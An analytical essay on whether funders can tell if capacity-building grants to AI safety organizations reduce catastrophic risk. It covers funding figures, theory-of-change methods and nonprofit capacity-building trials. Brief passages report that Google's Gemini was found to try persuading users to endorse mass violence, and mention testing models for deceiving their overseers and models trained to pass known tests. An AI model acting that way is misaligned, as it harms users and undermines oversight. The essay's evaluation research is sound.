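# Can funders tell whether strengthening AI safety organizations reduces risk?

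## What funders pay for, and why the result cannot be seen directly

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Its largest donors worry most about a catastrophe, such as AI systems helping someone build a biological weapon or acting on their own in ways people can no longer correct. Nonprofits, university groups, company teams and government institutes all do this work. Sometimes a donor pays one of them for a particular study or set of tests. Other funding goes to capacity building, which is meant to make an organization, or the whole field, more able to do its work through more staff, better management, steadier money or more people with the right skills.

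Funders hope that a stronger organization will do more or better safety work, and that this work will make a catastrophe less likely. Nobody can check this by looking at whether a catastrophe happens.

### Four kinds of strengthening

Help with management and operations is the clearest example. In June 2025 the funder Coefficient Giving recommended $227,000 for the nonprofit Successif to run RAISEimpact, a consulting programme for AI safety organizations. According to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting*, the consultants work with an organization's leaders to find what is holding it back, then help them change its leadership, management or culture. The grant produces no research directly, and its value depends entirely on what the client organizations do differently afterwards.

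Unrestricted core funding, which funders often call general support, is money that an organization may spend as it sees fit. In practice, it can pay for identifiable research as well as a bigger organization. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, to scale up. It also describes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch will use the growth to expand its benchmarking and data work and to add programmes on the economics of AI.

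Talent programmes are courses, fellowships and mentorship schemes that prepare people to work on AI safety. One of them, ARENA, teaches machine-learning engineering. It received about $1.04 million from Coefficient in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. Kairos is a nonprofit that supports university groups, holds workshops and runs SPAR, a large research mentorship programme. It announced $50 million from Coefficient for two years (Kairos, 2026), about 220 times the size of the RAISEimpact grant.

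Shared infrastructure serves many organizations or researchers. It includes offices, event venues, computing power and standing arrangements for coordination. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers office space, computing and grants at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports a less visible example, $301,600 for Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups across roughly 130 organizations. Dozens of groups had each tracked the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and written their own response, duplicating effort and contradicting one another in public.

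One grant can fund several of these things. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, has grown to 12 and aims for 18 by the end of the year. It is also building an operations team, an incubator for new organizations and a shared database of job candidates. Its $50 million pays for talent programmes, its own growth and infrastructure that others will use, so it will be hard to tell later which part of the money helped.

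### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding. It changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025 to reflect its turn towards working with many donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Most of its money still comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

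Those totals mix capacity building with research grants. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), written by a member of Coefficient's capacity-building team, gives a narrower figure of over $150 million, which the team gave away in 2025. The team has 11 staff, a third of the organization's AI grantmaking capacity. Its remit is talent for preventing global catastrophes of any kind, so most but not all of the money went to AI-related work.

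The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant-seekers and donors, gives the best overview of the other funders. Its figures cover all AI safety giving.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder backed mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $350M |
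| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Vehicle for the giving of Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | New platform on which several donors fund projects together | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
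| Manifund | Open platform for fast, public grants | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that now also makes grants | $0 | $4M |

The 2026 column totals nearly $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. The figures are rough, and some money appears in two rows because one funder passed it to another. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million, probably because the two counts include different grants. The Longview estimate doubles the figure for the first half of the year. The compiler extrapolated the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which names "AI Resilience" as one of three priority programmes, from $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes.

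The Long-Term Future Fund, a well-known source of small grants, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Many were the first funding a person or project received. In August 2026 its managers closed it, and EA Funds, which housed it, launched a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. The new fund started with about $1 million and will typically give less than $150,000 at a time. It expects most grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional great success to make up for the rest.

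The new fund succeeds the Long-Term Future Fund and overlaps heavily with it in scope, but it is a separate fund. The old fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the managers' reasons for stopping: other funders now fill much of the gap, unusual grants caused legal friction, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. About a quarter of the remaining money went to the new fund as its seed grant. The managers kept control of the rest, some $2.8 million, mainly to distribute through Lightcone Commons. They retired the name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team had yet to earn that reputation. Donors can therefore learn rather little about the new team from the old fund's nine years of grants.

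Much more money may be coming to AI safety. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. No one knows how much of that will reach AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But the prospect already affects what funders do. EA Funds argues that the shortage will be of organizations able to hire people and run projects, and Coefficient Giving wants to build a larger field now because organizations need time to grow. If a funder makes a capacity grant for these reasons, the benefit will come partly from work that another donor funds later.

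The people deciding on these sums have little time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal of May 2026, says that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. That speed probably won't reassure critics who already find AI safety grantmaking too informal. Hurrying may be justified if powerful AI is near, but it means that funders test their beliefs about what works only after the money has gone out, if at all.

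### Outputs, outcomes and the missing comparison

Such a test could measure outputs, which are the things an organization produces. For example, Kairos expected to hold six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026, and to take well over 500 people into the next round of SPAR. Anyone with access to the attendance lists can count these outputs.

An outcome is what changes as a result. Kairos searched its past participants and identified around 80 who had gone on to full-time roles at core AI safety organizations. But calling those jobs an outcome of its programmes requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programmes. Some of the 80 would have found such work anyway. Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of the moves, partly because many of these people had dealt with no other AI safety programme.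 That is some evidence, but they might still have found another route. Kairos also reports that applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and that many applicants said recent events in AI had triggered their interest. Those applicants may well have kept looking if SPAR had turned them away.

Jobs are still only an intermediate outcome. The final outcome is the chance of an AI catastrophe, and there the difficulty becomes much worse.

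### Why nobody can watch the risk fall

The Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, faces an easier version of this problem. When it posted *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the counters on its website stood at 473.7 million nets funded and 852.7 million people protected. Neither number is a count of lives saved. The second is exactly 1.8 times the first, so it comes from multiplying nets by an assumed number of people per net, not from observing how many people sleep under them.

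The charity can still estimate how many lives its nets save. Researchers have run trials in which they randomly chose which villages received nets first, then compared deaths among young children in the two groups. An evaluator can multiply the difference in death rates by the number of children a distribution covers, then adjust for how many families use the nets and how much malaria there is locally. Nobody learns which children would have died without a net. The estimate works because child deaths from malaria are common, there are many similar villages, and the effect shows up within a year or two.

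AI safety has none of these advantages. No AI catastrophe of the kind these funders fear has happened, so they have no past rate from which to measure a fall. They would also learn little from a decade without one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over some period is 10 percent, and an extremely good grant cuts it to 9.99 percent. Both figures are made up, but the same arithmetic works for others. The chance of getting through the period safely is 90 percent without the grant and 90.01 percent with it. The ratio is about 1.0001, so survival is almost no evidence that the grant worked. A catastrophe would also be very weak evidence that it had failed. Yet if the catastrophe would have killed all eight billion people alive, a cut of that size saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so the grant can be well worth paying for even though its effect is far too small to see.

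Statisticians detect small differences by collecting more cases. To detect this one by the usual standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect), a trial would need about 140 million worlds with the grant and as many without it. The funder can observe only one world, in which it has already made the grant.

People can disagree even about whether this work reduces or increases risk, whereas hardly anyone suspects that bed nets cause malaria. A reader of Kairos's announcement asked how Kairos would make sure that the people it trains do not help AI companies move faster. Bergal thinks capacity building has been extremely valuable but accepts that it can do harm. Observing the final outcome would settle such disputes, but funders cannot do that, so they have to rely on judgements about the steps in between.

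Many actors also share in any effect. Contribution means that an actor helped to cause a result, and attribution is the share of the result due to that actor. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked for the same thing directly. Founders Pledge reports that after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI quite plausibly contributed, but attribution is much harder because it requires separating FAR.AI's share of the drop from the shares due to Google's engineers or to pressure from regulators.

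Sometimes the attribution question has no single answer even when all the facts are known. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. When Bergal asked him what had mattered most, he said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", a mentorship programme where he developed his agenda and found his first colleagues. He also credited people who had encouraged him early on, personal grants that removed his money worries, and the donors who supplied Apollo's starting capital. If MATS, the personal grants and the starting capital were each necessary, it would be correct to credit each of them with the whole organization, but a funder who added up those credits would count Apollo three times. Coefficient's career surveys, which ask people in the field what influenced them, have the same problem on a larger scale.

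Funding can also take years to produce results. Someone gave Hobbhahn a book about superintelligence in 2015. He began safety research on the side in 2022, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and went through MATS in early 2023 before starting Apollo. A donor who had paid for the book would have waited about eight years to see an organization, let alone any effect on risk. Kairos thinks the process has sped up, and now estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to have an impact, down from one to three years. A shorter wait lets funders see useful work begin sooner, but it doesn't help them tell whether that work later prevented a disaster.

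Outside evaluators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the Transformative AI Fund for donors without having evaluated it, on the grounds that specialist grantmakers are generally the best route in a field where "impact is hard to measure". An evaluation is due in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), once the fund has a record of grants to examine, although the oldest grants will be only a few months old by then.

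## Drawing the causal chain from grant to lower risk

A funder has to write down the steps between a grant and a lower chance of catastrophe before judging them. Evaluators usually start with a logic model, a diagram that lists inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes in the order they should occur. A theory of change adds the reasons each step should lead to the next and the assumptions those reasons depend on. For example, a logic model might list "the organization hires a manager, then runs more tests." A theory of change would also include the explanation that researchers now lose a day a week to administration and that a manager would free up that day.

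The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) describes the usual chain of resources, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. People read it from left to right as a series of if-then statements. If a programme has certain resources, it can carry out certain activities; if it carries them out, it will deliver certain products or services, and so on. On the guide's timeline, the first outcomes should appear within one to three years. Impact, which it defines as fundamental change in organizations, communities or systems, should follow within seven to ten years, often after the grant has ended.

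*Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), by the Harvard evaluation scholar Carol Weiss, dealt with American foundations' broad programmes for poor neighbourhoods, which were so complex that some funders doubted whether ordinary evaluation suited them. Weiss proposed writing down the theory behind a programme in as much detail as possible, including its unstated assumptions, and then collecting data to find where the theory failed.

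### A $2 million grant, traced backwards

Suppose a funder gives $2 million to a 20-person nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, such as helping users break into computer systems or deceiving the people who oversee them. The nonprofit will spend the money on managers, recruitment and operations. The funder hopes for this chain:

grant → stronger organization → more and better tests → results used by developers or governments → safer decisions → lower risk

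It is better to draw the chain backward, starting from lower risk and asking at each step what would have to happen just before. Anyone who starts from the grant can easily list what the nonprofit already plans to do and assume that this work will do good.

A test lowers risk only if it leads someone who controls a dangerous model to make a safer decision, such as delaying its release, retraining it or limiting who can use it. Even then, a rival might release an equally dangerous model a month later, so the funder is also assuming that the same danger won't come from another developer. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), Apollo Research's account of how its own testing should help, includes a similar assumption. Apollo expected auditing to be much harder if anyone could train or heavily modify a powerful model.

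Test results lead to safer decisions only if the people who use them have both the power and a reason to act. When Apollo wrote its account, auditors could only make recommendations, and developers decided whether to follow them. Apollo saw little point in audits that led to no action. Developers do sometimes act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. But both testers are government bodies, and a company in a hurry to launch may find a 20-person nonprofit easier to ignore.

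The results also have to reach those people in time, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need access to the models and permission to assess them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's published policy at 25 percent for its commitment to having outsiders repeat its tests. That developer had promised to work with outside testers of its safeguards only if it judged that a release warranted it and if good testing was available. Secure facilities could give testers deeper access without exposing company secrets, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that what exists falls short of what is possible.

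Strengthening an organization will produce more and better tests only if weak management is limiting its testing. The limit might instead be model access, computing power or knowledge of how to test. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described the science of capability evaluation as underdeveloped, and hiring an operations director cannot fix that. Current methods can show that a model has a dangerous ability but, as Apollo concedes, they cannot show that it lacks one. Yet arguments that a model is safe often assume that if an ability didn't appear in testing, the model probably can't use it to cause harm, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Better tests should therefore miss fewer dangerous abilities, and funders can't tell whether they do by counting tests.

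The remaining link, from the grant to the stronger organization, assumes that good managers are available and that nobody else would have paid for them. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about 35 times the hypothetical grant. Donors with that much to give might have paid for the smaller organization's managers anyway, and METR may want to hire the same people. Either would be displacement, where a gain is cancelled because someone else would have filled the role, won the money or done the work.

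With the assumptions written down, the funder can list what it would expect to observe at each link and who else acts on it.

| Link | Signs that it held | Signs that it failed | Who else acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to stronger organization | New managers stay, and researchers spend more of their week on testing | Posts stay empty, or managers leave within a year | Other donors; employers competing for the same staff |
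| Stronger organization to more and better tests | The nonprofit tests more models, and other testers find few dangers it missed | Headcount grows but testing doesn't | Developers who grant access; researchers who invent test methods |
| Tests to results used | A developer repeats a test, or officials cite it before deciding something | Reports arrive after release, or nobody can name a reader who used them | Government institutes; developers' own testers |
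| Results used to safer decisions | A release plan changes after executives discuss the findings | The company praises the tests and releases the model on the original terms | Executives, investors, regulators, journalists |
| Safer decisions to lower risk | Skilled attackers cannot get round the new safeguard | Attackers defeat it, or a rival releases an equally dangerous model | Rival developers; people trying to misuse models |

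Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others, and *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) explains how to weigh them. A link has failed if its cause or effect is missing, but finding both supports it only weakly, because something else may have produced the effect. The effect's timing and size also help show whether the cause produced it. If a large new test comes out a month after the grant arrives, for example, the new managers probably had little to do with it. Some of the strongest evidence shows the cause at work. A record of executives discussing the nonprofit's findings before they postponed a release would be much stronger evidence than the report and the postponement alone.

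They also recommend describing how each step should work, since one arrow can stand for several routes. In their example, a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados could cut sales because shoppers mind paying more, which works only if they notice the increase. Or the increase could remind them of the government's health warnings, which works only if they remember the warnings and care about their health. A developer might likewise act on a test because the result worries its own engineers, which depends on their trusting the testers. Or it might act because it fears how regulators and the public would react, which depends on the testers being free to publish. A funder who writes only "results used" won't know which of these conditions to check, and might overlook a confidentiality clause that rules out publishing.

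Cartwright and colleagues warn that the case for a whole chain can be no stronger than the case for its weakest link, and is usually weaker when several links are doubtful. Weiss observed that evaluators of stop-smoking programmes focus on whether people quit, because medical researchers have already proved that quitting improves health. AI safety funders have no comparable proof for the later links in their chain, so they need evidence for those links as well as a count of tests.

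### Fellowships, policy groups and theory groups

A fellowship is meant to reduce risk through people rather than tests. Fellows must learn skills, take safety jobs they would not otherwise have taken, and do useful work that others then use. For a similar case, a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people, Weiss listed 15 assumptions between offering the training and the trainees becoming steady workers. For instance, trainees had to turn up, jobs had to exist in their fields, and employers had to hire them. Because so much could go wrong, Weiss thought that even the best such programmes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Policymakers hailed one in San Diego as a great success because about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs after two years. Some of that difference had faded by the fifth year. AI safety fellows probably start with much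 better prospects, but they need open jobs too. If EA Funds is right that the field will be short of organizations able to hire, another fellowship may train people who then can't find safety jobs.

A policy group produces proposals that it wants turned into enforced laws, rules or company policies. Its results are likely to be very uneven. *Our grantmaking process*, an AI safety fund's description of how it chooses grants, gives the example of a niche proposal that governments may ignore completely but that could also have an outsized influence on them. A funder can therefore learn little about how good the group is from a few years without a new law. The funder needs to look for smaller signs, such as officials asking the group for draft text, and to allow for the influence of companies and other campaigners pressing the same officials.

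The chain is longest for a theory group, which might study mathematically how an AI system could come to pursue goals that its designers did not intend. Other researchers have to build on its results, someone has to turn them into a practical method that nobody may be able to describe yet, and a developer has to adopt it. The Oxford-based Agile Initiative's *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026) reports that research teams find outcomes the hardest part of a plan to articulate, and advises them to think hard about what they want people to do with the research. A theory group might answer that it wants experimenters to abandon an approach if a theorem shows that it cannot work. Some groups won't be able to say who should use their results or what those people should do differently. *Our grantmaking process* says that its fund will still support work with a vague theory of change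 if it thinks the project is good enough. That can be a reasonable bet on talented people, but it leaves an evaluator with very little to test.

### Common faults

People who draw these diagrams often label the boxes carefully but don't explain the arrows between them. Davies (2018), in *Representing Theories of Change*, treats poor description of these connections as a widespread design weakness. The worst version for the testing nonprofit would be an arrow straight from "more tests" to "lower risk", because it would skip every decision by a developer or a government, and those are the links most likely to fail.

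Another mistake is listing an activity as an outcome. "Developers engaged" and "policymakers briefed" describe what the nonprofit did, not what changed as a result. A quick check is whether the nonprofit could achieve the listed item alone, in which case it is usually an activity. For example, sending a report to three developers is an activity, while a developer strengthening a safeguard is an outcome because the nonprofit cannot make that happen by itself.

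A straight causal chain also leaves out feedback loops. Good tests can earn a nonprofit a reputation and therefore better access, which makes more good tests possible. Loops can also be harmful. Apollo warns that developers may train their models to pass known tests, so a test could become less informative as more people rely on it. Cartwright and colleagues deal with loops by splitting them into a sequence of steps over time. For example, tests in 2027 lead to better access in 2028, which leads to better tests later that year. A funder can check each of those steps, whereas a circular arrow between "tests" and "access" would be consistent with almost any sequence of events.

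Many diagrams also have no branch for harm. Michael Bamberger, commenting on Davies's paper, gave the example of programmes that increase women's political or economic power. Researchers have often documented harm to the women themselves, including more domestic violence, but many theories of change omit it. For a testing organization, the most obvious harm is false confidence. Apollo accepts that audits could do more harm than good if people read too much into a clean result, or if a developer used one as cover for a dangerous release. Developers might also neglect their own safety work, expecting outsiders to catch any problem. In the hypothetical case, this branch would run from more tests to unwarranted trust and then to earlier releases. One early sign would be a company citing the nonprofit's tests to support claims the tests did not cover.

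*Our grantmaking process* describes screening for this kind of "safety-washing", and for work that could significantly speed up AI progress. The fund's reviewers score each application from −5 to +5, so they can rate a grant as net harmful. Organizations can also adopt their own safeguards. Apollo worries that auditors who depend on a few big customers will avoid criticizing them. METR reduces that risk by refusing money from AI companies, although it does accept significant free use of their models.

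### Do the diagrams impose a false order?

Geoff Mulgan, who ran the British innovation foundation Nesta from 2011 to 2019, argues in Nesta's *What's wrong with theories of change?* that these theories are often misleading because they tend to be far too linear and risk leaving no room for learning. He used to recommend first mapping the whole system of causes, showing how well people understand each connection and who can influence it. METR's history partly supports his objection. METR has mostly measured what AI agents can do, and a causal chain drawn only from those tests would have left out some of its other work. It also prototyped a way for developers to scale their planned safeguards to a model's measured abilities, and many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea.

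Mulgan still thinks every organization should have a coherent account of why its actions might work. Defenders of theories of change reply that the diagrams are hypotheses, to be revised as people learn. Weiss already took this view, and recommended following several possible routes to a result and abandoning one only when evidence showed that its effects had petered out. *Do we know what a Theory of Change approach actually is?*, from the development think tank ODI, compares the journey to sailing rather than taking a train. In *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change*, Vogel, Wood and Aston (2026) blame disappointing results on misunderstanding, misuse and a "poverty of imagination" about what the diagrams could be.

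That seems fair to the idea, but the misuse is common. In Bamberger's experience, an outside consultant often does much of the drawing at the start, and hardly anyone looks at the diagram again until the final evaluation report. *From thinking to ticking* (2025) describes a similar problem in higher education, where people can treat a theory of change as a form to fill in and leave its assumptions unexamined. There is also not much evidence that careful use helps. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, examined six published evaluations. The method had identified unnecessary programme components in at least one case, but the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the theory.

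Revising the theory can also make it impossible to refute. If a funder adds a new route whenever something good happens, no result will count against the original idea. Weiss expected loose theories to be hard to test, and suggested stating what they do not assume as well as what they do. Before paying the $2 million, the funder could agree with the nonprofit that if no developer or government has used a test result within two years, they will treat that link as broken. If the nonprofit's influence turns out to come from a policy idea, they can draw a new chain for it and look for new evidence, but they shouldn't count it as a success for the old chain.

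## Testing whether support made the organization stronger

The link from the grant to a stronger organization is the easiest to test. A funder can look at an organization's staff, plans and accounts within a year or two, and there are enough nonprofits to compare those that received help with those that did not. The best evidence comes from American charities working in areas such as youth services, hunger and homelessness. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on AI safety organizations.

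### The Compassion Capital Fund trial

In 2002 the US government set up the Compassion Capital Fund to strengthen small religious and community nonprofits serving poor neighbourhoods. Its Demonstration Program paid intermediaries, such as a local United Way and a council of churches, to train and advise these nonprofits and pass on small grants called sub-awards. A nonprofit could spend its sub-award on computers, software or a consultant, but not on services to clients.

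Minzner, Jastrzab and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Capacity among Nonprofits*, tested the programme for the research firm Abt Associates. The government required ten intermediaries to find about twice as many eligible nonprofits as they could serve. The researchers randomly assigned 237 of the 454 applicants to receive support. The other 217 formed a control group, which was to get no one-to-one help or sub-award from the intermediaries for 15 months. Both groups filled in a long survey before the assignment and again 15 months later. According to the 2014 journal version, *The Impact of Capacity-Building Programs on Nonprofits*, this was the first random-assignment evaluation in the field.

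The support was modest. On average, a supported nonprofit received 43 hours of one-to-one help, or about three hours a month, and its people attended a combined 66 hours of group training. About 78 percent of the nonprofits received a sub-award, which averaged $10,712. The evaluators put that at roughly 10 percent of the average participant's budget, but the average spending in their own tables puts it closer to 3 percent.

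About half of the control organizations found some kind of capacity building anyway, including 15 hours of one-to-one help on average, while 13 percent of those offered support received none. The trial therefore compared an offer of extra help with whatever nonprofits could find for themselves. That is close to the comparison a funder cares about, but it probably understates the effect on nonprofits that took up the help.

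### Which measures moved

The evaluators compared the two groups on 120 concrete measures, such as whether a nonprofit had a written strategic plan. With that many comparisons, about six would look statistically significant by chance. So they first ran a joint test in each of five areas to check whether the support affected that area's measures taken together. All five tests were positive. If the support had done nothing, differences that large would turn up about one time in a thousand or less.

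| Area | Concrete measures that moved | Example | Supported group, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational development | 8 of 37 | Has a written strategic plan | 43% to 64% | 45% to 53% |
| Programme development | 2 of 17 | Keeps records of the services it provides | 86% to 89% | 85% to 80% |
| Revenue development | 14 of 36 | Has received its first federal funding | 0% to 19% | 0% to 8% |
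| Leadership development | 2 of 5 | Board members had training in their role | 42% to 72% | 37% to 44% |
| Community engagement | 4 of 25 | Has partnerships with businesses | 49% to 49% | 43% to 35% |

Thirty of the 120 measures changed, five times as many as would be expected by chance. The government's summary, the Administration for Children and Families' *Building Non-Profit Capacity* (2010), presents the results as evidence that the programme increased organizational capacity. That is a fair reading, but much of the increase was in things the programme itself supplied. The evaluators list ten concrete measures with relatively large effects. Five of them count people going to training. Two others are whether the nonprofit had taken part in an assessment of its strengths and needs, which was the first service the intermediaries provided, and whether it had enough computers, a common use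 of the sub-awards. These seven measures are closer to activities than to outcomes, and the increases in them show that the nonprofits received the help.

The joint tests also drew on about 200 items, not 120. The extra items appear to come from questions asking nonprofits to rate their own progress towards a goal, from "not an area of focus at this time" to satisfied with what they had achieved. Support changed the answers to 19 of these 20 questions, compared with a quarter of the concrete measures. Perhaps intentions change before practices do, as the evaluators suggest. But after a year with an adviser, people may also have learned what they are supposed to focus on and rated themselves accordingly.

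Support did not significantly increase the number of clients. Supported nonprofits served an average of 413 individuals or families a month beforehand and 383 afterwards, while the control group's average rose from 300 to 387. After adjusting for other differences, the evaluators estimated that support led to 69 fewer clients, but the margin of error is about 200 either way, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain or loss. The same is true of total revenue, where the estimated gain was about $111,000 and the margin of error was more than $400,000.

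The results on fundraising were mixed too. Supported nonprofits sent more applications to federal agencies and foundations. Among those that had never had federal funding, 19 percent had received some by the follow-up, compared with 8 percent in the control group, though a few may have counted the sub-award, which was itself federal money. But the control group did better with state and local governments. It reported an average of $33,010 from them over the previous year, while the supported group's average had fallen from $50,121 to $9,743. The evaluators had not expected this. Supported nonprofits may have spent their limited time on federal applications and neglected state and local ones.

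The nonprofits reported all of these figures themselves. The evaluators promised that the intermediaries would not see the answers, but a nonprofit that had received money and advice might still have exaggerated its progress. The control group was also less likely to reply, with 137 of 217 organizations completing the full follow-up survey, compared with 207 of 237 in the supported group. The evaluators weighted the answers to allow for this, but they gave every organization in a group the same weight, which cannot correct for differences between those that replied and those that did not. Their adjustments for each nonprofit's age, spending and initial answers help somewhat. If the control organizations that replied were the better-run ones, the trial understates what the support achieved.

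The programme's logic model had six columns. The evaluators examined the first four, which end with changes inside the nonprofit, but not the last two, which cover better or more services and better outcomes for the people served. The trial therefore offers no evidence on whether a new strategic plan helped clients, though other researchers have studied effects beyond changes in capacity.

In *Effects of a Random Assignment Capacity-Building Intervention on Nonprofits' Evaluation Capacity*, Despard (2015) later tested whether more targeted help works better, comparing the 120 supported nonprofits that had received help with evaluation to 141 control organizations that had not. The odds of measuring client outcomes were about 2.6 times as high in the first group, whereas the original evaluators had found no significant effect on outcome measurement. But the nonprofits that took evaluation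 help may have been the ones that already cared about evaluation, and comparing only those nonprofits with the controls loses much of the benefit of random assignment. Despard also suggests that young and very small nonprofits may gain less from help, because they were less likely to measure outcomes. That does not show that the help had less effect on them, and the original evaluators found no difference in effect between new and established organizations.

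### Does a grant work as a seal of approval?

Tax records avoid some of the problems with self-reports. In *As You Sow, So Shall You Reap?*, Faulk and Stewart (2017) used 15 years of financial data from the annual tax filings of 260 nonprofits that had applied for capacity-building grants from the Meyer Foundation in Washington, D.C. They followed each organization for three years after the foundation's decision.

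NC State's *For Nonprofits, Even Non-Finance ‘Capacity Grants’ Stimulate Financial Growth* reports that organizations that received a capacity grant grew by around 10 percent over three years. About 38 percent of the applicants had asked for help with fundraising or financial management. Those grants raised income no more than grants for other purposes, such as improving a board, although one would expect them to raise it the most.

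Stewart suggests that a grant from a respected foundation acts as a seal of approval and makes the recipient more attractive to other donors, which would explain why the purpose of the grant made no difference. Meyer may also have been good at spotting organizations that were about to grow. In the foundation's own account, *Groundbreaking study shows positive impact of Meyer’s capacity-building grants*, Myers (2017) credits the grants with the growth, and Faulk says in American University's *Research Partnership Shows Impact of Capacity-Building Grants* that the study was able to identify their impact. But Meyer did not choose its grantees at random, so comparing them with the organizations it turned down cannot fully separate the effect of its money from the quality of its judgement.

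Under either explanation, a bigger budget is weak evidence of a stronger organization, because a grantee that doubles its budget after a Coefficient Giving grant may have become easier to fund without becoming better at its work. If the grant attracted donors by acting as a seal of approval, some of the extra money would probably have gone to another nonprofit otherwise (displacement). That signal might be especially strong in AI safety, where smaller donors may well take a Coefficient grant as a recommendation.

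### Scoring an organization's capacity

Many funders want a single measure of an organization's strength, and consultants have produced many questionnaires meant to provide one. For example, the consulting firm McKinsey published its Capacity Assessment Grid in 2001. It has 58 items under seven headings, including strategy, human resources and culture. The user rates each item at one of four levels, from a clear need for more capacity to a high level already in place.

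The Core Capacity Assessment Tool (CCAT) comes from another consulting firm, TCC Group. According to *Measuring Your Nonprofit's Effectiveness*, it has 146 questions, which senior leaders and board members answer in 30 to 45 minutes. The tool converts their answers into scores on a 300-point scale for leadership, adaptability, management, technical capacity and culture, and for 36 narrower topics such as fundraising skills.

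To be useful, a score like this must be reliable, meaning an organization that hasn't changed would get about the same score if it took the test again or a different manager answered. It must also be valid, meaning it measures strength and not something else, such as optimism. Few of the tools have passed any test of reliability or validity. *The Nonprofit Capacities Instrument*, by Shumate, Cooper and colleagues, describes a field of "competing but untested models" with no reliable and valid measure.

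If "programme development" is a real quality of an organization, a nonprofit that does well on one question about it should tend to do well on the others. *Can Nonprofit Capacity Be Measured?* (Despard, 2017) tested for this kind of consistency in answers from 1,221 nonprofits in an earlier study of the Compassion Capital Fund. A set of more than 40 indicators did not fit the five areas that the fund's evaluators used. A shorter set of 19 questions did fit four slightly different areas, but all 19 asked nonprofits to rate their own progress, so the questions that fit together best were also the most subjective. The concrete answers in the trial, such as whether a nonprofit has a written strategic plan, are still useful individually, but adding them up into five scores may not mean much.

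Chelladurai and colleagues also had to cut material when they turned the McKinsey grid into a questionnaire for sports bodies in Ghana. They wrote 79 statements covering 14 aspects of capacity, collected answers from 226 people and dropped the statements that did not fit with the rest, leaving 48 statements on 12 aspects. Shumate and colleagues used a similar process to reduce questions from several existing tools to 45 items covering eight capacities. Their university network, NNSI, calls the result "the only reliable and valid instrument available today" in *Nonprofit Capacity Assessment Tool*. The tool's developers are not the best judges of that, but published statistical tests do support it, and its questions are about what organizations do, not their attitudes.

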